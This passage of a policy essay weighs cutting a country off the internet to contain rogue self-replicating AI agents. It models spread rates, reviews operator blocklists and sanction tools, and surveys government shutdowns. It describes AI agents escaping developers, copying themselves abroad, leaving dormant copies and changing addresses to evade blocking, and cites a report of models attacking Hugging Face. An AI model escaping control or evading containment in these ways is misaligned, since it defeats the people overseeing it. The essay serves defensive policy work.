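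He found that a global shutdown faced formidable obstacles. The people who would have to cooperate are spread over many companies and countries. A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's copying and make it harder for scattered copies to coordinate. But even a successful one would "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would have to eradicate it by other means while coordinating without the internet. His layered strategy combines a shutdown with AI tools that attack the rogue system directly.

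Isolating a single country would also leave the agents running, for the same reason. Other parts of his analysis are less discouraging for one country, which has fewer links than the whole world. The companies at the outside ends of those links may be in countries that support the plan, and most of the harm would fall on one population instead of everyone.

Vermeer's conclusions also give the case some indirect support. He argues that if unilateral global action is unlikely to work, governments will have to rely on fast action arranged with partners beforehand, which could allow local, regional and national responses with less collateral damage. A planned isolation of one country could be one such response, but he does not examine that option, and his reasons for preferring local measures apply best where the local authorities take part.

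Vermeer and Gruetzemacher agree that disconnecting a country would only contain a rogue AI, but their conclusions are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it in his own. Both reason from how networks and software work, since nobody has yet had to disconnect a country for this purpose.

### When isolating one country would work

A simple epidemic model helps show what isolating a single country could achieve. Suppose that *m* copies of the AI reach computers outside the haven state each day, and that each makes an average of *R* further copies before somebody finds and removes it.

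If *R* is less than 1, every outbreak outside the haven eventually dies out. Counting itself, one arrival leads to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total. With *R* at 0.5, for example, that is two copies, so if 100 copies arrive each day, the outside world has to deal with about 200 a day while arrivals continue. A disconnection that stops 95% of the arrivals reduces this to about 10 a day.

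If *R* is greater than 1, the copies outside the haven can multiply without it. With *R* at 1.5, a single copy leads on average to more than 3,000 in the twentieth generation. Isolating the haven before many copies get out delays this growth but cannot stop it.

When *R* is below 1, a leaky isolation still removes most of the problem, because other countries can clean up the few copies that get through. When *R* is above 1, containment has to be perfect, because a program needs only one open path to copy itself abroad. So a lot depends on how well other countries find and remove agents. Customer checks, quick security repairs and the other measures that Barnett and colleagues suggest would all help to keep *R* down.

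Nobody knows what *R* would be for real agents, and it would change during an emergency because agents could improve and defenders could learn to recognise them. Still, the model shows when isolation is likely to be worthwhile.

For a cutoff to work well, few copies should be running outside the haven state. If most of the agents are already outside, cutting off the state affects only a small part of the population. Investigators can also deal with fifty copies much more thoroughly than with fifty thousand, so having few outside helps keep *R* below 1.

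The coalition has to act early, because the number of copies outside the country rises every day that the links stay open. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Those models were not building a population of copies, but agents that did so, with a new generation every twelve hours, would produce eight generations in that time. With *R* at 1.5, one copy would lead to about 26 in the eighth generation alone. Governments would probably need longer than four days to agree on isolating a country if they started discussing it only after the alarm. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that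 developers, AI security institutes and government departments improve their international coordination.

Acting early also means acting on weak evidence. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high-confidence verification before anyone uses Class 2 measures, but admits that it may not be available quickly. A coalition may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting on the first report could cut off millions of people by mistake. The coalition could limit the harm from a mistake by keeping the first isolation short and requiring a fresh decision, with published evidence, to extend it.

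Most of the country's links have to close for a cutoff to be worthwhile. When *R* is below 1, the benefit is roughly proportional to the share of arrivals that the coalition stops. Stopping half of them would halve the work for everyone else, which might not justify taking a whole country offline. A coalition that could not bring in the haven's main neighbours and carriers would probably do better to focus on lowering *R* at home.

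The coalition needs a plan for removing the agents before it reconnects the country. If their number doubled during the isolation and the coalition restored the links without removing the agents, about twice as many copies as before might get out each day. The isolation would have given other countries time to improve their defences, but otherwise it would have delayed the outbreak and made it larger.

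### An early case and a late one

In a hypothetical case, agents have escaped from a developer and installed themselves on 2,000 servers belonging to three hosting companies in one country. The government denies that the agents are there. Only 30 copies are running elsewhere. About 100 more spread abroad every day, and each copy abroad makes an average of 0.5 others before investigators remove it.

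If the links stayed open for two months, other countries would have to deal with about 12,000 new copies. If a coalition closed enough links to stop 95% of the arrivals, that number would fall to about 600, plus about 60 from the copies that were already out. Other countries could manage that many, and investigators would learn something from each copy they found.

Gruetzemacher calls this situation the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has become independent but is still vulnerable because it has not yet spread out or built up backups. In the imaginary country, the agents are also in data centres, where they are relatively easy to remove once someone has access. If the government let inspectors into the three companies after two months, the coalition could reconnect the country with reasonable confidence.

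Suppose nobody notices for much longer, and there are 50,000 copies in 30 countries, some on rented servers and others on personal computers. A tenth of them are in the haven state, and each copy makes an average of 1.2 others before anyone removes it. Isolating the haven perfectly would leave 45,000 copies outside, and the next generation would number 54,000. The coalition would have cut off an entire population to set the agents back by less than one generation.

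This is similar to what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm of autonomous replicating agents, which are not very sophisticated individually but are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread. Against a swarm, the effort of cutting off a country would be better spent finding copies in the 29 countries willing to look for them.

Even if the haven state holds only a tenth of the copies, isolating it could separate the swarm from its most dangerous members. This could happen if the most capable version of the agents needs large data centres and most of those available to it are in the haven. The coalition would need good intelligence to know whether this is so, and records of chip shipments would be one of the few sources it could check.

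The coalition would also find it hard to tell in the first few days which of these situations it was in. Thirty known copies abroad might be all there are, or investigators might have found only thirty out of ten thousand. A sensible coalition would search its own networks while preparing the isolation. If each search turned up many new copies with no connection to the haven, the coalition would have good reason to call off the isolation.

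### Removing the agents before reconnection

The removal plan is the weakest part of the case because it depends on the government that caused the problem.

A weak government might want the agents gone and accept help. The coalition could then send engineers and software into the country by air while the links were closed, so the isolation could be short. It would also be close to the agreed decoupling that Gruetzemacher had in mind.

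A government sheltering the agents might give in because of the harm isolation caused. The disconnection would then be a sanction as well as containment, which raises the same doubts people had about punishing Russia. The government could instead blame foreigners for its people's hardship and refuse to yield. The coalition might keep some influence by stating exactly what it needed to see before restoring each group of links.

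If the government never gave in, the coalition would have to either attack the machines, starting the war that isolation was supposed to avoid, or keep the country cut off. Gruetzemacher says that leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely is a sure way to neutralise a threat, but he calls it extreme and extremely costly, and thinks people would be unlikely to choose it. However, a coalition isolating another country may be more willing to let the isolation continue, because it does not bear most of the cost.

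The harm could also grow quickly. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply-chain shocks, though he notes that there is no historical example on this scale. An isolated country would keep its domestic networks, so it would suffer less than in the national shutdowns he discusses, but its importers, banks and airlines would still be in serious trouble. Whether containment justifies this harm and the damage to the internet elsewhere depends on how likely the agents are to cause a catastrophe if they spread.

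Even a cooperative government might find it hard to prove that the agents were gone. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could leave behind dormant copies that reactivate when the restrictions end. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre inspections as technically ready, but give the lowest of their three ratings to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. Inspectors could therefore probably clear three hosting companies, but not every laptop in the country. The coalition would have to reconnect the country while some risk remained. With *R* below 1 elsewhere, it could accept that risk, since a few surviving copies would not start another large outbreak.

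### The quarantine analogy

Supporters of isolation can compare it to quarantine. Health authorities restrict movement out of a place with a dangerous disease, even though most people there are healthy, to give everyone else time to prepare. The healthy people have done nothing wrong, and the authorities owe them food, medical care and an early release. On this view, disconnecting a country need not be a punishment or a judgement about its politics.

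The comparison with travel restrictions is useful in some ways. The arithmetic is the same, so travel restrictions, like an internet cutoff, work best when few cases have left and other places can control the ones that arrive. The comparison also explains why the coalition would have duties to the people it cut off.

But a quarantine normally has a natural end, because a person exposed to a disease either falls ill or is safe after a known period. A copy of a piece of software can stay inactive for as long as its storage lasts, so the end of an isolation would depend on inspections, and the two governments could disagree about many aspects of them. Doctors inside a quarantined city can also telephone colleagues elsewhere, whereas disconnection would cut the haven's engineers off from much of the outside help they need to remove the agents.

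The most serious problem is that cutting off a country that reports a rogue AI could discourage other countries from reporting. If a health ministry reports a new disease and other countries ban its travellers, the ministry's country loses tourists and trade for being honest. Other governments will notice, and the next one to find something worrying may wait a few weeks to make sure before reporting it.

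The same could happen with AI agents. A country with good monitoring might be the first to find them on its networks. Suppose that it would lose an amount *L* if it were cut off, and that other countries have a 40% chance of discovering the agents if it says nothing. If the coalition cuts off any country known to have agents, the country loses *L* by reporting them and an average of 0.4*L* by keeping quiet. Leaving aside the damage the agents do at home, the government would do better to keep quiet. The coalition would then learn about outbreaks too late for isolation to contain them. So a policy of isolating infected countries could prevent the early reporting it needs to succeed.

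A supporter of isolation can reply that the coalition should cut a country off for refusing to act, not for having agents on its networks. A country that reported its agents and let others help remove them would keep its links, while one that hid them would still risk losing *L*, so reporting would become the better choice. This also fits the reason for isolation, since a country that is cleaning up its networks is not a haven state.

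The reply works less well for a country that is honest but too weak to remove the agents. If it stays connected, copies will keep getting out. If the coalition cuts it off, it loses internet access because it reported. The coalition could address this with compensation. If it covered more than 60% of *L* for countries that reported, and nothing for countries caught hiding agents, a government facing the 40% chance of discovery would still do better to report. The compensation could include emergency supplies and priority for reconnection. It would be expensive, but finding out late would probably cost much more.

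Some governments might also stay silent because they are embarrassed or are using the agents themselves. But hiding an outbreak could be harder, and so less attractive, than the example suggests, because agents that attack foreign computers leave evidence with their victims, and security companies can publish what they find without asking any government.

Governments would struggle to make these promises believable, because frightened governments may want to cut a country off as soon as an outbreak is reported. An agreement signed in advance, with the money already set aside, would be harder to abandon than a statement made during the crisis. Even so, other governments would probably judge it by what happened to the first country that reported agents on its networks.

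## The middle view: operators decide, and whole countries are never cut off

Both sides so far have argued about whether to cut off a whole country. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), an open letter prompted by Ukraine's requests, proposed instead that network operators block particular military and propaganda networks and leave everyone else online. The letter, dated 10 March 2022, came from 36 people and organisations, most of them from the internet's technical community. A coalition facing rogue agents might similarly block the machines running the agents instead of the whole country.

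### The letter and its proposed body

One of the organisers was Bill Woodcock, who directs Packet Clearing House, which runs internet exchange points and domain name servers. Three members of the European Parliament signed, as did the heads of the German exchange operator DE-CIX and of the Czech and Dutch domain registries. An ICANN director and a RIPE NCC board member also signed, although both bodies were refusing to act. The signatories complained that ICANN and RIPE NCC had answered Ukraine "in the narrowest possible terms".

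They agreed with much of the Internet Society's case. They thought disconnecting a population was disproportionate, because it takes away information that might turn people against a war and leaves them with whatever their government chooses to provide. They also thought governments should not force the internet's governing bodies to impose sanctions. But they thought the internet community could impose sanctions during a war if it chose them through its own procedures, aimed them precisely and judged them against goals set beforehand.

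To do this, they proposed a small new body to assess violations of international norms. If its members reached consensus, it would publish the offender's addresses and domain names in two public data feeds. A network that subscribed would connect its routers to the first feed, which uses BGP, to learn which addresses to refuse. Its resolvers would receive the second feed as a response policy zone (RPZ), a list of names that a resolver should not look up in the normal way. Someone trying to open a listed site would get an error or no answer.

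Subscribing would be voluntary and would need no new technology, because operators already block spam and malware this way. By 2022, Spamhaus (2012), an organisation that tracks online abuse, had offered internet providers a BGP feed of addresses to block for almost ten years. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, told a mailing list of network operators that the new feeds would be empty "99% of the time".

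Some engineers wanted no list at all. In *Keep the Internet Open*, Helsingius (2022) forwarded the letter to a RIPE mailing list, along with an appeal that the network engineer Daniel Karrenberg had launched the evening before. Karrenberg acknowledged that people used the internet for purposes many engineers deplored, but urged everyone to stay connected to every part of the region.

### What each measure would break

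In the letter's annex, the signatories consider how much each possible measure would hurt the target and how it would affect everyone else. They include some measures that Ukraine had not requested.

Removing a country's top-level domain from the root zone would invite technical fragmentation more directly than any other measure on the list. The signatories expected the country to set up an alternate root almost at once, and other countries to leave the common system with it. Earlier alternate roots mostly failed, but they had no government that could order every provider to use them. Removal would also do little to the country's military, which is unlikely to rely on name servers outside its control, and most of the harm would fall on civilians. ICANN cannot target the measure more narrowly, because it can act only on a whole top-level domain and not on a single name beneath it.

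ICANN could instead leave the domain in place and remove its DNSSEC signature, which lets computers check that a name leads to the right address. This would not split the network, but people might be warned that their bank's real website was fake, or reach a fake one without warning.

A government that lost its website certificates could quickly get new ones, because hundreds of organisations issue them and a significant number of these are under government control. Private banks and charities would be exposed to fraud until they found replacements. The signatories did not take this further, but many of those banks and charities would probably turn to state-controlled issuers, which outsiders could not force to revoke certificates. Citizens would then have to set their browsers to trust the state's issuer. Since any issuer can certify anyone as the owner of any domain, the government could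 impersonate foreign websites to its own people. This would be governmental fragmentation, and partly technical, because browsers abroad might reject certificates that everyone in the country had to accept.

The signatories saw one moderately effective use for revocation, making browsers show a warning before opening a propaganda site. But this usually requires the certificate's issuer to cooperate.

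Disabling particular root servers would achieve nothing. The root zone is public, and almost any name server can keep a copy.

Withdrawing addresses can be more precise than deleting a domain, because a registry can act against one organisation. But the organisation could keep using the addresses, which could lead to the conflicting claims that Campbell and Gahnberg described. Withdrawal might also weaken trust in the registry. At IGF's *Geopolitical neutrality of the Global Internet* (2022), a conference session on the letter and Ukraine's requests, Bastiaan Goslings of RIPE NCC said that the registry's authority rests only on trust. Anyone who lost that trust could, technically, set up their own registry.

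A coalition would probably be most tempted to alter the RPKI and similar records that networks use to check routes. A registry could change them so that the target's announcements looked invalid. Larger, better-secured networks check these records automatically, so some would stop carrying the target's traffic without being asked, and neighbouring civilian networks would be unaffected. The signatories thought this would be precise, quick, reversible and reasonably effective, but they rejected it as "an unacceptable risk". Operators adopted these checks to protect themselves, and some might abandon them after seeing them used for sanctions. The measure would then work less well next time, and routing would be less secure for everyone, including countries outside the dispute.

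The signatories preferred voluntary blocklists, which they said had "no significant costs or risks". This seems too strong. People could reach a listed address through some providers and not others, which would be commercial fragmentation if operators chose freely and governmental fragmentation if the law required them to subscribe. According to *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), which the signatory Niels ten Oever co-wrote, internet sanctions span the usual three kinds of fragmentation. But a blocklist avoids the main problem with altering RPKI records, because an operator who disliked the sanctions feed could drop it and keep its spam filters and route checks.

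| Measure | Effect on the target | Damage to shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-level domain | Little on the military, severe on civilians | Alternate roots, perhaps in several countries |
| Remove its DNSSEC signature | Little on the military, more fraud against civilians | Names that nobody can verify |
| Revoke certificates | Little on the government, moderate on propaganda sites | Probably a move to state-controlled issuers |
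| Disable particular root servers | None | None |
| Withdraw addresses | Little by itself | Conflicting claims, possibly rival registries |
| Alter routing security records | Fast and fairly large | Networks abandoning route checks |
| Publish voluntary blocklists | Depends on how many networks subscribe | Small differences in what each provider's customers can reach |

### How the list became a government list

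The proposal changed considerably within months. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that Woodcock described an Internet Sanctions Project at the DEF CON security conference in August 2022. It aimed to give internet providers a machine-readable record of the people and organisations that governments had sanctioned, so the community would no longer need to decide who deserved to be on the list. Woodcock said the project took its definition of badness from human rights and international law rather than applying an "internet definition of badness".

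He explained the practical difficulty to the IGF session later that year. Only Britain published its sanctions in a machine-readable form in one predictable place, and its system was broken when he last checked. Governments transliterated Russian names differently, so his group had found 23 versions of the phrase for "joint stock corporation". Operators faced with such lists tended to do nothing or to block too much. He said that the technical side was "largely done" and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was coordinating the remaining work of making governments' lists compatible. This appears to be the last detailed public account of the project's progress.

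Woodcock wanted governments to have a larger role because, he said, engineers were experienced at blocking malware but had no particular expertise in sanctions. Iria Puyosa, a researcher from Venezuela, pointed out that most of the world has no seat at the OECD. So the project kept the letter's technology but moved away from its idea that the internet community should make the decisions.

Experience since then suggests that sanctions lists often have patchy effects. The EU's sanctions on Russian media named organisations but not their domains, so operators or member states had to choose what to block. *Internet sanctions as a response* (2024), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes tests on several sets of networks, run from volunteers' phones and a worldwide system of measurement devices, that found inconsistent blocking. *Sanctions and the Internet*, Badiei's RIPE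 NCC-funded study, reports the same complaint from service providers affected by sanctions. They also said that if every European company stopped serving Russian ones, the traffic would still reach Europe through Asia, at a higher cost.

In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned MediaLand, a "bulletproof" hosting company, one that tolerates criminal customers. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found that the company's network was still hosting suspicious domains and scanning the internet in the last week of January 2026. Team Cymru sells security data and its chief executive signed the 2022 letter, so it has an interest in stronger blocking. But if a criminal host can stay active for two months after being publicly sanctioned, a list of rogue agents' addresses probably wouldn't isolate them unless networks adopted it much more widely.

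### Listing agents that can move

A state broadcaster is easy to list because it wants an audience, so it keeps its name and tells people where to find it. Rogue agents have no such reason to stay in one place. They could rent a server at a new address or send their traffic through an unlisted machine in the same country. They also need domain names less, so blocking them would depend mostly on the BGP feed.

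Defenders of lists can reply that blocklists already follow moving targets. Woodcock told the IGF session that Quad9, a free public resolver, was blocking about four million items at any time and replacing 400,000 a day, so an average entry lasts about ten days. He recalled that about 0.06% of the entries were mistakes, which would be 2,400 at any moment, and that Quad9 corrected them within minutes. But this is mostly evidence about blocking domain names. The criminals Quad9 blocks also need victims to find them, which makes them easier to notice than an agent that stays quiet between attempts to copy itself.

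How well a list works depends largely on how long agents keep the same address. Suppose an agent keeps each address for *T* days, investigators take *D* days to find and list it, and a share *a* of networks subscribe. If *D* is less than *T*, the list stops roughly *a*(1 − *D*/*T*) of the agent's attempts to reach other networks. If 80% of networks subscribe, and agents spend ten days at each address and are found after one, the list stops about 72% of attempts. In the earlier example, where 100 copies a day left the haven and *R* was 0.5, other countries would deal with about 56 copies a day, compared with 200 with no response and 10 if a disconnection stopped 95% of arrivals. If the agents moved every day, the list would stop nothing, because each address would be out of date by the time it was listed.

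This estimate is optimistic in assuming that a blocked agent gives up instead of trying a network that doesn't subscribe. But the agents' need for powerful hardware might keep them in place. If they were all on 2,000 servers at three hosting companies, operators could list those companies' addresses in an afternoon and leave the rest of the country connected. This is the best case for the middle view, and a coalition could try such a targeted block before considering anything larger.

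The worst case is a haven where agents have spread to home computers. Internet providers often change their customers' addresses, and many customers may share one address, so operators would have to list whole providers to keep up. If this went on long enough, the list would cover most of the country, and the operators would have cut off its population without anyone having decided to. The letter's first principle would require them to stop before that. Someone who thinks the agents could cause a catastrophe might refuse to stop, and a precise tool would not settle that disagreement.

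A haven government could make blocking harder by moving addresses between networks. Commercial suppliers claim they can track such moves. ThreatSTOP's *Keeping Sanctions Straight* advertises the company's service for reclassifying blocks of addresses within minutes when they move between Ukraine and Russia.

### Whether enough networks would subscribe in time

Dozens of authors took ten days to write the letter. *Sanctioning Governments on the Internet*, a sympathetic commentary from the time, predicted that consensus on sanctions would come "much too slowly" to help with the immediate crisis. In the earlier example of agents that copied themselves every twelve hours, one copy could become thousands in ten days.

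The community could avoid most of the delay by agreeing on the criteria before an emergency. It could decide once that addresses running rogue agents belong on the list and leave the individual entries to investigators, as it already does with malware. But that would change the design quite a lot, because Woodcock imagined a list that would be empty nearly all the time and change only after a debate, while a list of agents would change every hour.

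Voluntary adoption should also work better against rogue agents than against a government. An operator gains little by blocking a Russian broadcaster and may lose customers, but it protects itself by blocking computers that are trying to break into its network, whatever other operators do. People subscribe to spam and malware lists for the same reason. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, told the IGF session that shutting off the routing system was the wrong way to deal with bad behaviour, but he thought a responsible provider should discard or divert the traffic of an attack in progress. Blocking agents that attack other computers seems closer to that than to a sanction, so engineers who opposed the 2022 letter might accept it.

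Networks that didn't subscribe to the list would be a serious weakness, particularly if they belonged to careless providers where agents could survive easily. Governments could order them to subscribe, and in an emergency many governments probably would. Operators would then be carrying out the state's orders rather than deciding for themselves, but the list would still harm far fewer people than a full disconnection.

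### A standing list as a precedent

The strongest objections came from other network operators, who replied to Woodcock's announcement the same day. Randy Bush said he would probably stop the few services he provided to Russian users, but he worried about operators "setting ourselves up as legislature, police, judge, and jury". Mel Beckman asked who would count as a propaganda agency, since both sides in American politics accuse each other of propaganda. Brandon Price argued that there was no realistic way yet to carry out these disconnections, so creating a framework for them could only produce more of them.

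Woodcock replied that operators make this kind of decision about spam, malware and phishing every day. Dozens of feeds already existed, he said, and none had become an authority. He also thought limiting the list to military and propaganda networks would keep it from growing. He saw the real danger as governments trying to disconnect whole countries, which a narrow list would help prevent.

Woodcock's reply is partly right. A private list that operators can ignore is a weaker precedent than a government order, and a competing list can replace it if its managers behave badly. But the argument that a sanctions feed needs almost no new work also supports the critics. Engineers built these feeds to stop spam, and the letter proposed using them against armies and broadcasters because they already existed. Using them against AI agents would be a third purpose, and would make a fourth easier to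 propose.

Price's objection depends on what would happen without a list. In 2022, he had a good case, because ICANN and RIPE NCC were refusing to disconnect Russia and most operators were still carrying its traffic. But Cogent and Lumen were pulling out of Russia even though no framework existed, so he was wrong to think that disconnections could not realistically happen. In an AI emergency, frightened governments would press operators much harder to cut off the whole country. A list that gave those governments a narrower option might well reduce disconnection, as Woodcock hoped.

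Sylvain Baya, who replied the next day, described how even a narrow list could end in isolation. In his example, operators block a government's propaganda network, the government retaliates by cutting the country's remaining links, and its people are left with only official information. A haven state could react the same way. This might contain the agents better than the list did, since a government can close links that outsiders cannot reach. But it would also give the government the national gateway that the Internet Society feared, and the government could tell its people that foreigners had started the blocking.

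Beckman's complaint about vague terms is easier to answer for AI, because whether a computer is running a rogue agent is a question of fact, unlike whether a broadcaster is spreading propaganda. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the computer, so an official could get an opposition newspaper's server listed by falsely reporting rogue agents on it. Publishing the evidence, setting a short time limit and letting the owner challenge the entry would make this harder. The first two safeguards would also suit a full disconnection.

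## Would other governments cite it to justify their own shutdowns?

Cutting off a whole country would set a far more visible example than blocking a list of machines, and some governments would surely cite it the next time they shut down their own networks. But sceptics doubt that the example would cause anyone to lose internet access, because governments already shut down networks hundreds of times a year, often without explanation.

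### How many shutdowns there already are

The digital-rights group Access Now counts internet shutdowns each year with #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 organisations. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016 only 28 countries had any (The Wire, *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, 2026). India accounts for 920 of the 2,102 shutdowns recorded since 2016, although its yearly number has more than halved since 2018, to 65 in 2025 (The Indian Express, *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies*, 2026). Myanmar had the most in 2025, with 95, and its military government imposed 76 of them.

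These totals depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now compiles them from technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. It counts each school exam period as one shutdown, however many times the connection is cut. Iraq's exams therefore count as six shutdowns in 2025, although the government cut the whole country's connection 36 times and the Kurdistan region's another 16. The total also includes blocks on single platforms, so Albania's one-year ban on TikTok counts the same as a national blackout.

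The Internet Society keeps a separate record of shutdowns, which the Venezuelan group Conexion Segura y Libre helped to audit. Their *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 shutdowns for exams in 2025, compared with Access Now's 11. Of the shutdowns it records since 2019, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days.

Access Now linked 125 shutdowns in 2025 to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to exams, with some overlap. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they did give a reason, it was usually national security or public safety. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Access Now's Zach Rosson, lists five large shutdowns from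 that autumn, in Afghanistan, Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria. The authorities officially justified or acknowledged only one of them.

The sceptics' case is fairly strong. If a lack of good excuses were holding governments back from shutting down the internet, they would presumably use the excuses they already have more often.

### Iran, Afghanistan and Russia

Iran cut off nearly all internet access from 16 to 21 June 2025, during its war with Israel. Officials mostly cited national security, and one spokesperson said the government was responding to Israeli cyberattacks. Iran cut access again in January 2026 while suppressing mass protests. VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) describes an almost complete 20-day shutdown, and The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* reports a cutoff of several weeks. But VOA's *Iran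 government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026) calls it a severe slowdown.

A third blackout began at the end of February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It lasted 88 days and cut the country's connectivity to about 1% of its pre-war level. The monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide blackout on record. Iran's president ordered the communications minister to restore access on 26 May, but a court halted the order, and users said their connections fell far short of what the government had promised. A government spokeswoman later blamed wartime conditions for continuing slowdowns.

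Afghanistan's Taliban government imposed four shutdowns in 2025. In September it cut off part of the country, reportedly "to prevent immoral activities", and two weeks later it cut off the whole country, which has more than 43 million people. The nationwide shutdown lasted about two days. It grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut emergency communications in areas still recovering from a major earthquake. It also cut the last link to the outside world for women and girls whom the Taliban had already barred from school and work.

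Russian regional and national authorities have been switching off mobile internet since May 2025, mostly with the stated aim of stopping Ukrainian drones. Rosson and Anthonio's partners report hundreds to thousands of interruptions in virtually every region, but Rosson and Anthonio themselves had verified only 17 domestic shutdowns for the year, including blocks on messaging apps. They doubt the official reason, since drones can fly without mobile internet. They cite The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, which counted about 200 mobile shutdowns in May and June 2025. No drone attack took place in 26 of the affected regions.

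None of these governments relied on another country's shutdown as a precedent. Iran and Russia mentioned foreigners only as attackers. This excuse is more useful than a precedent because it makes the shutdown look like self-defence, and governments can use it before anything has happened. In 2019, a researcher in St Petersburg told DCD that the authorities were presenting Russia's internet isolation law as protection against an "external kill switch". Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains three years later, when Moscow had already been ordering blocks on social media and news sites for two days.

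Governments that cite security threats to justify internet shutdowns could easily cite rogue AI agents too, because a claim about them would be even harder to check than one about drones. Russians can at least notice when no drones have come to their region, but few people could tell whether an AI agent was running on a server in their city.

### Governments that have not done it before

The sceptics' argument applies best to governments that shut down the internet every year. A government that has never done so may have more use for an excuse, particularly if it cares what its voters, courts or allies think. Rosson and Anthonio list seven countries as newcomers to shutdowns in 2025.

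| Country | What the government cut or blocked | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | TikTok, for a year from March | Violence among children |
| Angola | Internet service, for at least three hours on 19 July | Planned protests over fuel prices |
| Cambodia | Links from Thailand, on 13 June | Border tensions and a Thai threat to cut the links |
| Lithuania | Two Russian social networks, in May | EU sanctions on Russia |
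| Panama | Internet and phones in one province, for nearly two weeks in June and July | Protests, under a state of emergency |
| Papua New Guinea | Facebook, for two days in March | "Misinformation and pornography" |
| United States | TikTok and its sister apps, for about 14 hours in January | National security |

At least four of these governments (Albania, Lithuania, Papua New Guinea and the United States) gave a public reason or relied on a specific law, a better record than that of the governments facing protests elsewhere. So justifications seem to matter more to newcomers. The newcomers' measures were also mostly mild. Four of the seven blocked only particular apps, and none cut off a whole country for more than a few hours.

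A coalition's disconnection of a state that harbors rogue AI would be a poor precedent for most other governments' shutdowns. A government that wants to ban an app to protect children gains nothing by citing a measure against rogue AI. The precedent would have been more useful to Angola and Panama, which were facing protests.

Critics of the Papua New Guinea ban worried that the government was testing future shutdowns. The police minister had acted under a 2024 law that gives the government sweeping powers over digital communications in the name of fighting terrorism and cybercrime. It could cover rogue AI agents with little rewriting. Officials there would therefore not need a foreign example to give them legal authority for a shutdown, but an example might make them more willing to use that authority.

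### Do shutdowns spread from one country to another?

There is some evidence that they do. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre looked at countries with no recorded shutdown, year by year from 2020 to 2025. A country's chance of having its first shutdown in a given year was 9.5% if a country sharing a land border with it had an active shutdown the year before, and about 1.0% if none did.

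This comparison cannot show that governments copied each other, and the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre do not claim that it does. Neighbouring countries often have the same wars and economic shocks, and similar election calendars. If a conflict crosses a border, both governments may cut their networks independently. The comparison did not adjust for any of this. The record also starts in 2019, so the study treated a country such as Cameroon, which imposed a 94-day shutdown in 2017, as having no earlier shutdowns.

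Exam shutdowns look more like borrowing. Over the period, more countries in the Middle East and North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan adopted them, though exams, unlike a regional crisis, don't force several governments to act at once. Officials could easily have seen neighbouring countries do it and decided it was acceptable. But these countries also all had students who cheat, and several ministries could have thought separately of shutting off the network, an obvious if crude response. Syria has continued the practice since the fall of the Assad government that started it, so a ministry used to a reason for shutdowns can apparently keep using it after the people who first gave it are gone.

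Schneier and Rosson write that countries "seem to be learning from each other". They base this on the growing number of shutdowns and of countries that impose them, but domestic causes could also explain that growth. They themselves attribute much of the rise since the pandemic to democratic decline and to protests over economic hardship and corruption.

Officials may learn methods from one another as well as justifications. A government might learn from Iran that a state can disconnect its whole population for 88 days and survive, or that it can give a small group full access while restricting everyone else. Either lesson would probably be more useful to it than a precedent to cite. A coalition that cut off a haven state from outside would teach governments less about how to shut down their own networks, because it would be cutting the links from the foreign end.

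### Thailand's cuts across the border

Several governments already cut off people's internet access in other countries. Access Now counted 18 of these "cross-border shutdowns" in 2025, affecting people in seven countries and territories. Most were acts of war, including seven that Israel imposed in Gaza and three caused by Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's energy system. A government could already cite these as examples of external disconnection, though none was imposed by a broad coalition on a whole country.

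Thailand's cuts had a purpose closer to containment. Criminal gangs run online scams from compounds on the Myanmar side of the border, in areas where nobody was stopping them. Thailand began trying to cut off their services in 2024, and in 2025 it twice ordered a halt to internet, phone and electricity supplies to border areas of Myanmar. The scam centres switched to Starlink satellite terminals and their own generators. Local residents, already living through a civil war, lost their ordinary service, and the scam centres sold them electricity at a large markup.

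In June 2025, as tensions rose on the border with Cambodia, Thai authorities warned that they would cut power and internet service to Cambodia to fight call-centre scams there. A few days later, on 13 June, Cambodia itself cut the internet links from Thailand, which put it on Access Now's list of newcomers. Thailand also ordered its own providers to stop serving Cambodia.

Thailand's threat probably led Cambodia to cut its own links, which it might otherwise have left alone. But Cambodia had no need to cite Thailand's earlier treatment of Myanmar, and cutting the links first may have been a way to look strong in a border dispute. A haven state facing a coalition's ultimatum could do the same, so a threat of disconnection might leave people without access even if the coalition never carried it out.

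Thailand's case is reassuring but weak evidence that other governments won't cite a shutdown to justify their own. None of the official reasons that Rosson and Anthonio report for 2025 refers to Thailand's actions or to any other country's shutdown. But Thailand's cuts affected mostly border areas and drew limited attention abroad, and Thailand is not a leading defender of internet freedom. Other governments would find it harder to ignore a disconnection by governments that regularly condemn shutdowns.

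### The norm against shutdowns

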